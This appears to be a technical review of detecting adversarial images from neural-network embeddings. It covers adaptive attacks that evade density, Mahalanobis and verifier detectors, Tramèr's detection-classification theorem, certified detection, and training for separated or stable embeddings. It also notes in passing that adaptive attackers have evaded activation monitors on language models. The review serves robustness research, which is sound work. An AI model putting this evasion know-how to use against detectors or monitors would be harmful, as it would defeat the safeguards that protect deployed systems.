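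On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.006, so nearly every adversarial image looked more typical than nearly every benign one. A detector that also flagged images for being too typical could have caught many of them. But an attacker who knew about this check could aim for an average score, as Carlini and Wagner did when they aimed for the middle of the benign densities.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector remained partly effective against adaptive attacks. It is a second network, called a verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and is then trained on images designed to fool both networks. It flags an image as suspicious if it gives a low probability to the classifier's answer. At a false positive rate of about 5%, it caught 39% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, 42% on SVHN and 47% on STL-10. Without the training on adaptive attacks, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.01 instead of 0.82.

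This protection did not carry over well to attacks limited by L2 length. With a limit of 3.0, the verifier caught only 3% of attacks on CIFAR-10. The larger limit may explain part of the drop, because a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 length of only 1.74.

There is a clearer exception outside image classification. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) studies general-purpose networks for data made of linked points. A test that flags unusually low or high density detected attacks almost perfectly on low-dimensional representations, even when the attacker tried to keep the density normal, but it was weak on high-dimensional text embeddings. One possible reason is that an attacker with few dimensions to work in has little room to change the network's answer without changing the density. Image embeddings usually have many more dimensions, so they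 are probably closer to the text case.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that adaptive attackers have also evaded monitors that read language models' internal activations.

### Does evasion at least cost the attacker more?

A detector that can't stop every attack may still be useful if it makes attacks harder. Some detectors, such as the density detector on MNIST and the dropout detector, force the attacker to make a larger change. Dense layer analysis stopped 17% of attacks when the change was limited to 0.01, but none at 8/255. Yun and colleagues' detector also did much better at the smaller limit. Forcing a larger change helps if it pushes the attack past a limit that matters, such as the point where people notice it. On CIFAR-10, the evidence suggests that most detectors can be evaded with changes well below that point.

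Extra computing time is a weaker argument. Bryniarski and colleagues' attacks took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet, on one graphics processor. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That seems right for an attacker who can prepare images in advance on their own computer.

### Hiding the network or the detector

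Real attackers may not have the network's weights. To test this, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker one half of the MNIST training data and the defender the other half. The attacker trained a substitute network, attacked it, and tried the resulting images on the defender's network. Without a detector, 98% of these images fooled it, but their average L2 change was 5.1, compared with 2.05 when the attacker had full access. Adding the extra "adversarial" class as a detector left the success rate the same and raised the average change by only 4%, to 5.3, so most of the added difficulty came from hiding the network.

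Tramèr and colleagues also think attacks through a substitute network are fairly weak unless it is very similar to the real one. Even the best typically succeed less than half the time. But an attacker who can send images to the real network doesn't need a substitute. Some attacks use only the labels it returns, and these can do as well as gradient-based attacks if they run long enough.

Such attacks send many similar images, which a defender can look for. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that examines the history of queries. An existing adaptive attack evaded it, but only by adding substantial noise. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would have to do the same, though one attack is little evidence for that general claim. This approach also cannot protect networks whose weights are public, because the attacker can run them privately.

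A defender could instead publish the network and hide only the detector. Lee and colleagues argue that access to their class means and covariance is a strong assumption, because computing them requires information about the training data. The evidence suggests that similar data is enough. Borji's attack worked on a detector fitted to images separate from the attacker's. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the density detector worked equally well, without changing the images more, when the attacker had 5% of the training data and the defender used the other 95%. Means and densities are averages over many images, so two samples from the same source give similar values.

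Keeping a trained detector secret also gives little protection. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the classifier but not the detector, which read a hidden layer, trained a substitute detector and built attacks against that. These attacks still succeeded 84% of the time against the real detector, and 98% of the time when the perturbation was 28% larger.

A secret that can't be estimated from data might hold up better. The honeypot detector uses random patterns planted during training and a random selection of units. Bryniarski and colleagues broke it with full access, so we can't tell from their result how well it works while the patterns remain secret. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but think a convincing test should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training method and query access.

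### Making the defence random

A defender can also make random choices each time an image arrives, so that even an attacker with full access can't predict them. Attackers usually respond by searching for an image that fools the defense on average over many random choices.

Athalye and colleagues used this averaged attack against a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image before classification. The defence had kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack, and they had dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. The averaged attack reduced accuracy to 0% at 8/255, even though an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten. This defence tried to classify altered images correctly instead of detecting them, but the logit detector with random noise failed in much the same way.

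Randomness does make the attack harder, because an image that must work on most random versions of a network needs a larger change than one made for a single fixed version. Carlini and Wagner found that attacking the dropout detector was nearly as hard as attacking an unknown network, and they considered it the only one of the ten detectors they hadn't completely broken.

### One layer among several

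Using several detectors helps if the attacker can't evade all of them within the perturbation budget. In Borji's study, images designed to evade the last-layer detector still triggered a detector on an earlier layer 22% of the time. When the attack targeted both layers, neither detector caught anything.

Fort had more success by averaging the Mahalanobis scores of two different networks. At 1/255, the AUROC was 0.69 for the pair, compared with 0.56 and 0.55 for the single networks. Fort also tried relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all classes together. Combining the two ideas raised the AUROC to 0.79, which is still far below the 0.98 for unaltered images. These figures come from a simple 30-step attack with an arbitrary step size, so a better attack might lower them.

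A detector can also serve as a filter against attackers who don't adapt to it. The results against oblivious attackers are relevant for this use, and the main drawback is false alarms. The filter's usefulness depends on how many real attackers know about it and try to evade it, which laboratory tests can't measure.

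## Is there a limit in principle to detection from embeddings?

Adaptive attackers have evaded most published detectors, but this doesn't prove that they will evade every future one. Two mathematical arguments do set limits on future detectors. The first starts from the information that an encoder discards and applies to any detector that uses only the embedding. The second, from Tramèr, applies to every detector, including those that use pixels or several layers. Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector robust to all attacks within a given budget could turn it into a classifier that correctly labels images altered by up to half that budget.

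### When two images share an embedding

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a truck until its embedding is exactly that of a benign photograph of an automobile. A detector that uses only the embedding has to treat the two images alike. It gets at least one of them wrong, because accepting both lets the truck pass as an automobile and rejecting both raises a false alarm on the photograph. If the attacker could do this for every truck in a test set, using a different automobile each time, no defense that uses only the embedding could be robust on more than half of these images.

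Partial overlap between benign and adversarial embeddings also sets a limit. Let P be the distribution of benign embeddings and Q the distribution of embeddings that a particular attack produces. A detector flags every embedding in some set A. Its false positive rate is P(A), and its false negative rate, the share of adversarial samples it misses, is 1 − Q(A). Their sum is

P(A) + 1 − Q(A) = 1 − (Q(A) − P(A))

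The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest value of Q(A) − P(A) over all sets A. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 1 − TV(P, Q). A detector reaches this minimum if it flags exactly the embeddings that are more common under Q than under P. No detector beats guessing when TV is 0, and a perfect detector exists when TV is 1.

For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means half a unit apart, TV is 0.20, so the error rates add up to at least 0.80. With means four units apart, TV is 0.95 and the minimum sum is 0.05.

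Passing from pixels to embeddings can only reduce TV. Anyone who has the image can run the encoder and apply the embedding detector's rule, so every embedding detector is also a pixel detector. The reverse isn't true. An invented example with three possible images shows what the encoder can cost the defender:

| Image | Share of benign inputs | Share of adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0 |
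| b | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| c | 0 | 0.9 |

With access to the pixels, the best detector flags only c. It raises no false alarms and misses 10% of attacks, so TV is 0.9. If the encoder gives b and c the same embedding, a detector that flags this embedding catches every attack but also flags 40% of benign inputs, and one that doesn't flag it misses every attack. TV falls to 0.6, and the smallest possible sum of error rates rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If the encoder had merged a and b instead, TV would have stayed at 0.9, because the best detector accepts both anyway.

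A detector's measured true and false positive rates give a lower bound on TV. For example, rates of 90% and 5% mean that TV is at least 0.85. But this bound holds only for the tested attack. The attacker chooses Q, and an adaptive attacker looks for one close to P.

### A near match is weaker than an exact one

An encoder may compress 3,072 pixel values into 64 numbers, so many images share any given embedding. There may still be none within 8/255 of a given truck image. Feature-matching attacks usually end with an embedding that is close to the target but not identical to it. The collision argument requires identical embeddings, so it doesn't apply in those cases.

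If all benign embeddings had the value 0 on some axis and all adversarial ones had 0.001, TV would be 1, and a detector that used the third decimal place would make no mistakes. What matters is the gap relative to the natural spread of benign embeddings. For two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart,

TV = 2Φ(d / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With a gap of 0.1, TV is 0.04 if σ is 1 but almost exactly 1 if σ is 0.01. An attacker who wants to hide therefore has to match benign embeddings most closely in the directions where they vary least, which are also the directions that Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily.

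An adversarial embedding that nearly matches a clean one defeats a detector whose score changes slowly. If the score changes by at most K per unit of distance, two embeddings a distance d apart have scores that differ by at most Kd. The defender can use a steeper score to tell them apart, but the attacker can then change that score a lot by moving the embedding slightly.

### Why the embedding can still make detection easier

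The limit on TV concerns the best possible detector, which knows both distributions exactly. A real detector has a limited set of rules and limited data, so an embedding may be more useful to it than the pixels, even though the embedding contains less information.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that captures this difference. Let Y be the fact to predict (here, whether the input is adversarial), X the data available, and V the set of prediction rules that the observer can use. The usable information is

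I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log p that any rule in V achieves, where p is the probability the rule gives to the true answer. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for rules that ignore X. If V contains every possible rule, I_V is Shannon's mutual information and no processing of X can increase it, but processing can increase I_V if V is restricted. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain as much Shannon information as the plain text, but hardly anyone can use that information until the messages are decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same idea to language data, where embeddings are easier to learn from than raw word sequences.

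Suppose a quantity u is 0 for every benign image, and an attack changes it to 1 or −1 equally often. A detector that can only flag values of u above a threshold misses half the attacks unless it also flags every benign image. If an earlier step computes u², a threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups perfectly. TV is 1 before and after squaring, which adds no information but puts the existing information in a form that a threshold can use.

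An encoder may do the same for a detector that measures distance from a class mean, since distance reflects the class much better in embedding space than in pixel space. The detector also has far fewer dimensions to model in embedding space.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

A detector is robust on a benign image at distance ε if it labels the image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr's theorem shows that a detector that is robust at distance ε on some share of benign images can be converted into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share. The classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on benign images.

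The classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label that the detector gives it.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

To see why this works, take a budget of 8/255 and a truck image x on which the detector is robust. An attacker changes x by at most 4/255 to produce x̂. There are three cases:

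- **The detector accepts x̂.** The altered image is within 8/255 of x, so a robust detector that accepts it must label it "truck".
- **The detector rejects x̂, and the search finds an accepted image x′.** This image is at most 4/255 from x̂, which is at most 4/255 from x. By the triangle inequality, x′ is within 8/255 of x, so the detector must label it "truck" too.
- **The search finds nothing.** This can't happen, because x itself is within 4/255 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.

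The classifier therefore answers "truck" every time. It can fail only on images where the detector isn't robust.

In a diagram, a large circle of radius ε surrounds the truck. Green areas are images that the detector labels "truck", and grey areas are images it rejects. If the detector is robust, the circle contains only green and grey, and its centre is green. The altered image lies within ε/2 of the centre, and the search covers a small circle of radius ε/2 around the altered image. The small circle therefore includes the green centre and stays inside the large circle, so every accepted image in it is green. If the attacker could move the image further than ε/2, the small circle would extend past the edge of the large one, where the detector might accept images as automobiles.

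The construction resembles a standard method for correcting errors in transmitted messages. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. It can correct one flipped bit by choosing the nearest valid message, so 010 is read as 000. Here a benign image corresponds to a valid message, and the attack corresponds to the flipped bits.

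The theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier because the search is far too slow. With 8-bit images and a radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values has up to nine possible settings, so there are up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to check. Gradient methods could speed up the search but might miss the accepted image. However, the construction needs no training data beyond what the detector already used, which matters when judging whether a detector's results are believable.

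Some limits on classifiers also carry over to detectors. For certain tasks, researchers have proved that any classifier with high accuracy on benign inputs must have low robust accuracy at some distance d. A detector then faces the same limit at distance 2d. (Tramèr's paper gives the distance as d/2, but the theorem supports only 2d.)

### From a robust classifier to a robust detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on the input, then searches for any image within ε/2 of it that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input. Otherwise it returns the label.

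Suppose this detector accepts an altered truck x̂ as an automobile, with x̂ at most ε from the original x. The classifier must then label every image within ε/2 of x̂ "automobile", including the image halfway between x and x̂. But that midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier isn't robust on the original truck at distance ε/2.

Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof needs a midpoint between two inputs. One always exists under the L2 and L-infinity norms, but not always when distance is the number of changed pixels. If two images differ in three pixels, for example, a midpoint would have to differ from each of them in 1.5 pixels, which is impossible.

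The detector is less accurate than the classifier on benign images because it rejects any that are too close to a class boundary, even if the classifier labels them correctly. Its accuracy on benign images therefore falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255 has 93.6% accuracy on benign images and 75.28% robust accuracy. The detector built from it would be robust at 16/255 on 75.28% of images but would reject at least 18% of benign ones. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved a related trade-off for a problem with two classes. The option to reject inputs increases robustness only if it also lowers performance on unaltered inputs, however the designer chooses which inputs to reject.

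In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested a practical version of this detector that used PGD in place of the exhaustive search. An adversarially trained ResNet-20 had a robust accuracy of 44.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When the model could reject images whose label PGD managed to change within 2/255, its robust accuracy rose to 63.4% under an attack designed for this defence. But elsewhere the paper reports only 45.8% for an adversarially trained model with rejection under the same type of attack, so the gain may be much smaller.

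Palumbo and colleagues reached 73.9% by also training on the unlabelled test images after the attacker had altered them. They checked this figure against the theorem and found it was below the 79% that the best classifier then achieved at 4/255. The check is only approximate because Tramèr's proof assumes a fixed detector.

### What fourteen published detectors implied

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 detectors. Most of their designers hadn't reported robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr calculated a lower bound from the figures they gave:

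robust accuracy ≥ 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate − error rate on benign images

For example, a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10, which gives at least 56%. If this figure held against every attack within the budget, the slow classifier would have at least the same robust accuracy at half the budget. Tramèr compared it with the best robust accuracy known for a classifier at that distance. These are the results for detectors that use embeddings, logits or other hidden layers:

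| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Raghuram and colleagues' layer statistics | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
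| Raghuram and colleagues' layer statistics | MNIST, L2 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| Logits under random noise | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier would have been more robust than any known at the time. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough, so the detectors were probably less robust than reported.

The MNIST result for layer statistics is the clearest warning sign because its budget of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. With that budget, an attacker could often replace one digit with another, and no detector can be robust against that.

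Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as estimates of worst-case performance. This is a little unfair to those who never claimed worst-case robustness, but it shows why a high detection rate against PGD or Carlini-Wagner images shouldn't count as evidence of robustness.

Passing the check isn't evidence of robustness either. The logit detector passed, since its implied 66% was below the 79% that classifiers could reach, but an adaptive attack later fooled it every time.

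Tramèr thinks it unlikely that heavy computation alone could make the slow classifier that good, because lack of data seems to limit robustness more than lack of computing power does. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and still do much worse on new ones. The slow classifier also uses its extra computation only when classifying an image, not during training.

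### The same comparison in 2026

Classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey, but some of the implied results are still out of reach. *VanillaBench* surveyed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026, when its newest models dated from 2024:

| Dataset and budget | Highest robust accuracy | Accuracy of the same model on benign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
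| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The Mahalanobis detector's figures imply a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. The leaderboard's best is only 75.28% at the smaller budget of 8/255, and robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. The figures for kernel density and the layer statistics can't be compared directly with the leaderboard, because they imply classifiers that withstand L2 attacks of size 1.35 and 2.0, and the leaderboard tests L2 attacks only at 0.5.

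Larger networks and more data probably won't close the gap soon. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 74% robust accuracy at 8/255, using 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They extrapolated from many smaller training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%.

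In a small study, they also estimated that people classify only about 90% of such altered images correctly, because roughly one in ten no longer fits its original label. With the methods of the time, a network would need about 10³⁰ operations to match this accuracy. If a CIFAR-10 detector had more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255, Tramèr's theorem would therefore imply that there is a classifier more accurate than people at 8/255.

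### Certified detectors

All these robust accuracies are estimates, whereas a certified method proves that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given image. *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) developed such a method for detection because adaptive attacks had broken most earlier detectors.

We can certify a prediction even though nobody can list every embedding an attacker can reach. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) calculates a larger, simpler region that contains all the reachable activations. If the network gives the same label throughout this region, no change to the input within ε can alter it.

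A defender can turn the same calculation into a detector by rejecting every input that fails it. Suppose the network classifies an image of a truck correctly and an attacker finds a misclassified version within ε. The original image is within ε of the altered one and the network gives it a different label, so the altered image must fail the test. The detector therefore catches every adversarial example made within ε of a correctly classified image. It also rejects some benign images, either because they are close to a decision boundary or because the simpler region is too large.

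Tramèr compared certified classifiers and detectors on CIFAR-10, using L-infinity budgets:

| Detector's budget | Certified robust accuracy with detection | Certified robust accuracy of a classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The detection figures are from Sheikholeslami and colleagues, and the classifier figures are from a separate method published in 2020. The converse theorem implies that the classifier with 39% at 4/255 can be turned into a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. The practical detector is within two percentage points of that 39%.

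The close match is consistent with detection roughly doubling the size of perturbation a defender can handle, though Tramèr considers the comparison less meaningful for certified methods. Extra computation clearly helps with certification, since with unlimited computation a defender could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the perturbation budget.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues' certified detection method assigns suspicious inputs to a single "abstain" class. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) later used several such classes in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* and achieved a better balance between accuracy on benign images and certified robustness. They had to add a training penalty to make the network use all of them.

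### What the theorem leaves open

Tramèr's theorem shows that robust detection is about as hard as robust classification at half the distance, ignoring computing time, but it doesn't make robust detection impossible. Human vision suggests that robust classification is possible for most small changes to an image, and an advance in robust classification would also yield better detectors, though they might be slow.

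The result applies only when a metric measures the size of the change, because its proof relies on the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches, which change one connected area of a picture as much as the attacker likes, don't meet this condition. If an attacker puts a small patch in one corner of a picture and then another in the opposite corner, each change is small, but a single patch covering both corners has to be nearly as large as the whole picture, which violates the triangle inequality.

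The theorem also doesn't limit the detection of oblivious attackers. A detector can catch 99% of ordinary PGD images without being robust to every change within the budget, so that detection rate implies nothing about classifiers. Readers also can't apply Tramèr's check to a paper that reports only an AUROC, because an AUROC doesn't determine the error rates at any one threshold.

For some artificial tasks, finding a robust classifier is possible in principle but would take too long. The theorem also doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector for such a task, because the classifier built from that detector would be slow.

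In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study attackers and defenders with limited computing power, and let attackers send any inputs, not just slightly modified benign ones. They prove that every classification task that is easy enough to learn has an attack or a defence, possibly both, that uses an amount of computation S and succeeds against all opponents limited to less than about √S. The attack makes all these weaker defenders fail on many inputs that they cannot tell from natural ones, while the defence withstands all the weaker attackers.

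The guarantees are modest. With one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on at least 21% of its inputs and changes how often defenders raise an alarm by at most 2 percentage points. The alternative defence may still give wrong answers on 54% of an attacker's inputs without a noticeable change in its alarm rate. The proof also doesn't show which of the two exists for a real task such as CIFAR-10.

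Detecting adversarial inputs and answering them correctly may not be equivalent when an input has many acceptable outputs. In an earlier version of *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved that the two defences are equivalent for classification. But under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a generative task for which a defender can answer adversarial inputs correctly even though it provably can't detect them.

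## Can a network be trained so that adversarial embeddings stand apart or stay in place?

Most detectors take the classifier as given and look for adversarial examples among its embeddings. A defender who controls the training can also try to change where those embeddings land. The defender can train the network to embed an altered truck image in a region that benign images don't use, and then reject it. Alternatively, the defender can try to keep the embedding close to those of other trucks, so that the network still classifies the image as a truck and no detection is needed. Tramèr's theorem holds however the defender trained the network, so it limits both approaches.

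### Giving adversarial examples their own cluster

In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, Joe and colleagues train a network to separate adversarial clusters from benign ones, because they found that the two overlap a lot in ordinary networks. Their encoder outputs m numbers, divided into one block of l numbers per class. The centre for a class is M throughout its own block and 0 everywhere else. With three classes and blocks of two, the centres are (M, M, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, M, M, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, M, M).

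They model benign embeddings as a Gaussian mixture, in which each class follows a normal distribution around its centre, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. For k equally common classes, the density at an embedding h is

p(h) = (1/k) Σ N(h; μ_i, I)

All classes have the same spread, so the most likely class is the one with the nearest centre. Adversarial examples get an extra cluster centred on the origin. The midpoint between two class centres is as far from the origin as from either centre.

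Each training step works as follows:

1. **Attack.** PGD alters every image in the batch to bring its embedding as close as possible to the nearest wrong class centre. This fools the classifier and the detector together, because both rely on that distance.
2. **Relabel.** If the embedding gets within the acceptance radius of the wrong class, the attack has succeeded and the image receives the label "adversarial", with the origin as its target. If the attack fails, the altered image keeps its original class.
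3. **Update.** The weights change to bring each embedding closer to its target centre μ.

Apart from a constant, training maximises the average of exp(−½‖h − μ‖²) over the successful attacks plus its average over all other images. Joe and colleagues average the two groups separately because one successful attack among a hundred other images would otherwise have little effect. The method assigns failed attacks to their true class, so it trains for some stability as well as separation.

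The trained network assigns each image to the class whose centre is nearest to the image's embedding, and flags the image if that distance exceeds the class's radius. Each radius is set so that 1% of the class's benign images are flagged. The adversarial centre is used only during training.

### How well the separation holds under attack

Joe and colleagues used seven attacks. Four had full access and took the detector into account: PGD, PGD with momentum, Carlini-Wagner and FGSM. The other three had less access. One transferred images from a substitute network, one estimated gradients from the output probabilities, and one used only the labels. An attack succeeded if it started from an image that the network had classified correctly and accepted, and found a version that was misclassified and not flagged.

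The paper reports reducing worst-case attack success by up to 45% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, without specifying whether these are percentage points or relative changes. The two measures are close here. On MNIST, success fell from 95% with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, to 51% with the paper's method, a drop of 44 points or 46%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 99% to 72%, which is 27 by either measure. More importantly, attacks still succeeded on about half of the MNIST images and nearly three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images.

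These are the success rates of untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false positive rate. The two methods on the right flag images on which the classifier has low confidence.

| Limit on the change | With adversarial cluster | Same training, without the cluster | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.03, as in training | 40% | 55% | 44% | 40% |
| L-infinity 0.06 | 61% | 89% | 80% | 82% |
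| L2 1.0 | 48% | 60% | 67% | 74% |
| Sum of all changes at most 50 | 72% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| At most 20 pixels | 53% | 60% | 53% | 64% |

At the budget used in training, the extra cluster was no better than TRADES. Its advantage appeared mainly with kinds and sizes of change absent from training. The advantage also depended on comparing the methods at the low false positive rate. Across all thresholds, the AUROC at 0.03 was 0.69 with the cluster and 0.91 with TRADES.

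The column without the cluster comes from a control experiment in which every altered image kept its original label, so the network trained only for stability. Separation clearly helped on CIFAR-10 but sometimes did harm on MNIST. When the attacker could change only 25 pixels, success was 45% with the cluster and 12% without it. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 57% of the time with the cluster, 17% without it and 7% against TRADES, even at a more lenient false positive rate of 2%. Joe and colleagues left this attack out of their worst case, so the worst case on MNIST is at least 57% rather than the 51% they reported.

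The MNIST comparison has another weakness. Even when the attack could change every pixel without limit, it fooled an ordinary classifier only 1% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate. An attacker with that much freedom can replace the whole image, so the attack's search must have been failing, and the results for that baseline provide little evidence.

The same unlimited attack succeeded almost every time against the new detector, and no black-box attack did better than adaptive PGD. Both results suggest that the detector's gradients were informative. The figures also pass Tramèr's check, because a 40% success rate at 0.03 leaves a robust accuracy of about 50%, and ordinary robust classifiers could already reach 79% at half that distance. No one seems to have independently re-tested the method, so the evidence still comes from attacks that its designers chose.

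### Keeping embeddings where they were

The most direct way to train for stability is to penalise movement. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay trained on one-step adversarial examples and added the term

λ₂ Σ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

to the loss, where x′ is the altered version of x. On MNIST, this raised accuracy against an iterated version of FGSM from 60% to 89%, while accuracy on benign images fell only from 99.6% to 99.5%.

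A network can also lower this penalty by making all its embeddings smaller. If every image had the same embedding, the penalty would be zero, but the classifier could not tell classes apart. On CIFAR-10, a larger λ₂ improved accuracy under iterated attacks but reduced it on benign images, and training broke down when λ₂ exceeded 0.3. Na and colleagues attribute this to classes starting to overlap as the embeddings shrink.

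Standard adversarial training has no such term and only requires the network to classify PGD images correctly. Su and colleagues trained a VGG and a ResNet18 this way on CIFAR-10 until they classified every training image correctly, with and without the perturbation. The embeddings of the benign and perturbed images collapsed around the same equally spaced class means, though the perturbed embeddings were somewhat more scattered. A rule that assigns each training image to the nearest class mean was therefore robust too.

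This probably has the same cause as ordinary neural collapse, since tighter clusters of perturbed images lower the loss further.

On new images, however, robust accuracy was below 40%, and the perturbed embeddings formed no regular structure. Even the benign test embeddings were further from collapse than in an ordinary network. Adversarial training kept the embeddings of the training images in place, but did so for only a minority of other images.

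### Robustness without collapse

TRADES uses a different loss:

cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x′))

Here f is the network's output probabilities. The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original, and β is the weight given to this difference. Su and colleagues set β to 6. Both terms fell towards zero, but the embeddings stayed roughly ten times further from collapse than under standard adversarial training, and the class means never became equally spaced.

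In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) measured 53.9% robust accuracy for a TRADES network under AutoAttack at 8/255, so at least some of its robustness appears to be real. However, *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, describes work showing that some settings of TRADES hide useful gradients from the attacker, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

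Collapse is therefore not necessary for robustness, and ordinary networks show that it isn't sufficient either.

A network's output probabilities can stay stable while its embedding moves. With ten classes, the probabilities depend on at most nine directions in embedding space. A ResNet18 embedding has 512 dimensions, so an attack could move it a long way in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 503, without changing any probability. The TRADES loss wouldn't penalise that movement, but a detector or a person looking at the whole embedding would still see it.

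### Embeddings for inputs from no known class

Out-of-distribution detection, where a network has to recognise inputs that belong to none of its classes, requires both separation and stability. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) distinguish two attacks on such a detector. An attacker can alter a familiar image, such as a horse, so that the detector rejects it, or alter an unfamiliar one, such as a handwritten digit, so that the detector accepts it. The defender wants the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar inputs to stay apart, and wants both to stay in place when the inputs are altered.

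Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, start with an adversarially trained encoder. They fit a normal distribution to the embeddings of each class and draw points from its unlikely regions to stand in for unfamiliar inputs. A further layer then moves each embedding z along a path given by

dz/dt = h(z)

An equilibrium is a point z* that does not move, because h(z*) = 0. It is stable if nearby points flow back to it. In one dimension, take h(z) = −2(z − z*). A displacement from z* shrinks by a factor of e^(−2t), so 0.005% of it remains at t = 5. In many dimensions, the matrix of derivatives of h takes the place of the −2. Displacements shrink to zero if each diagonal entry is negative and larger in size than all the other entries in its row combined. The training loss is therefore lower when h is close to zero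 at the training points and the matrix has this form. A final layer with perpendicular weights pushes the familiar and unfamiliar equilibria apart.

In their main test, CIFAR-10 images were familiar and CIFAR-100 images unfamiliar. PGD attacked both kinds at 8/255, aiming directly at the detector's score:

| Method | AUROC without attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, ordinary network | 0.89 | 0.04 |
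| Mahalanobis distance, adversarially trained network | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| The new method without its stability terms | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| The full method | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Adversarial training alone was far from enough to protect the Mahalanobis score. The full method was much more robust, with its AUROC falling only to 0.76 under an adaptive version of AutoAttack, but it still wasn't accurate enough for most practical uses. At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate was 39% without an attack and 45% with one.

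The stability guarantee also applies only to embeddings that start close enough to an equilibrium. It doesn't limit how far a change of 8/255 in the pixels can move the embedding before the flow begins. If the attack pushes the embedding into the region around the wrong equilibrium, the same flow moves it toward that equilibrium.

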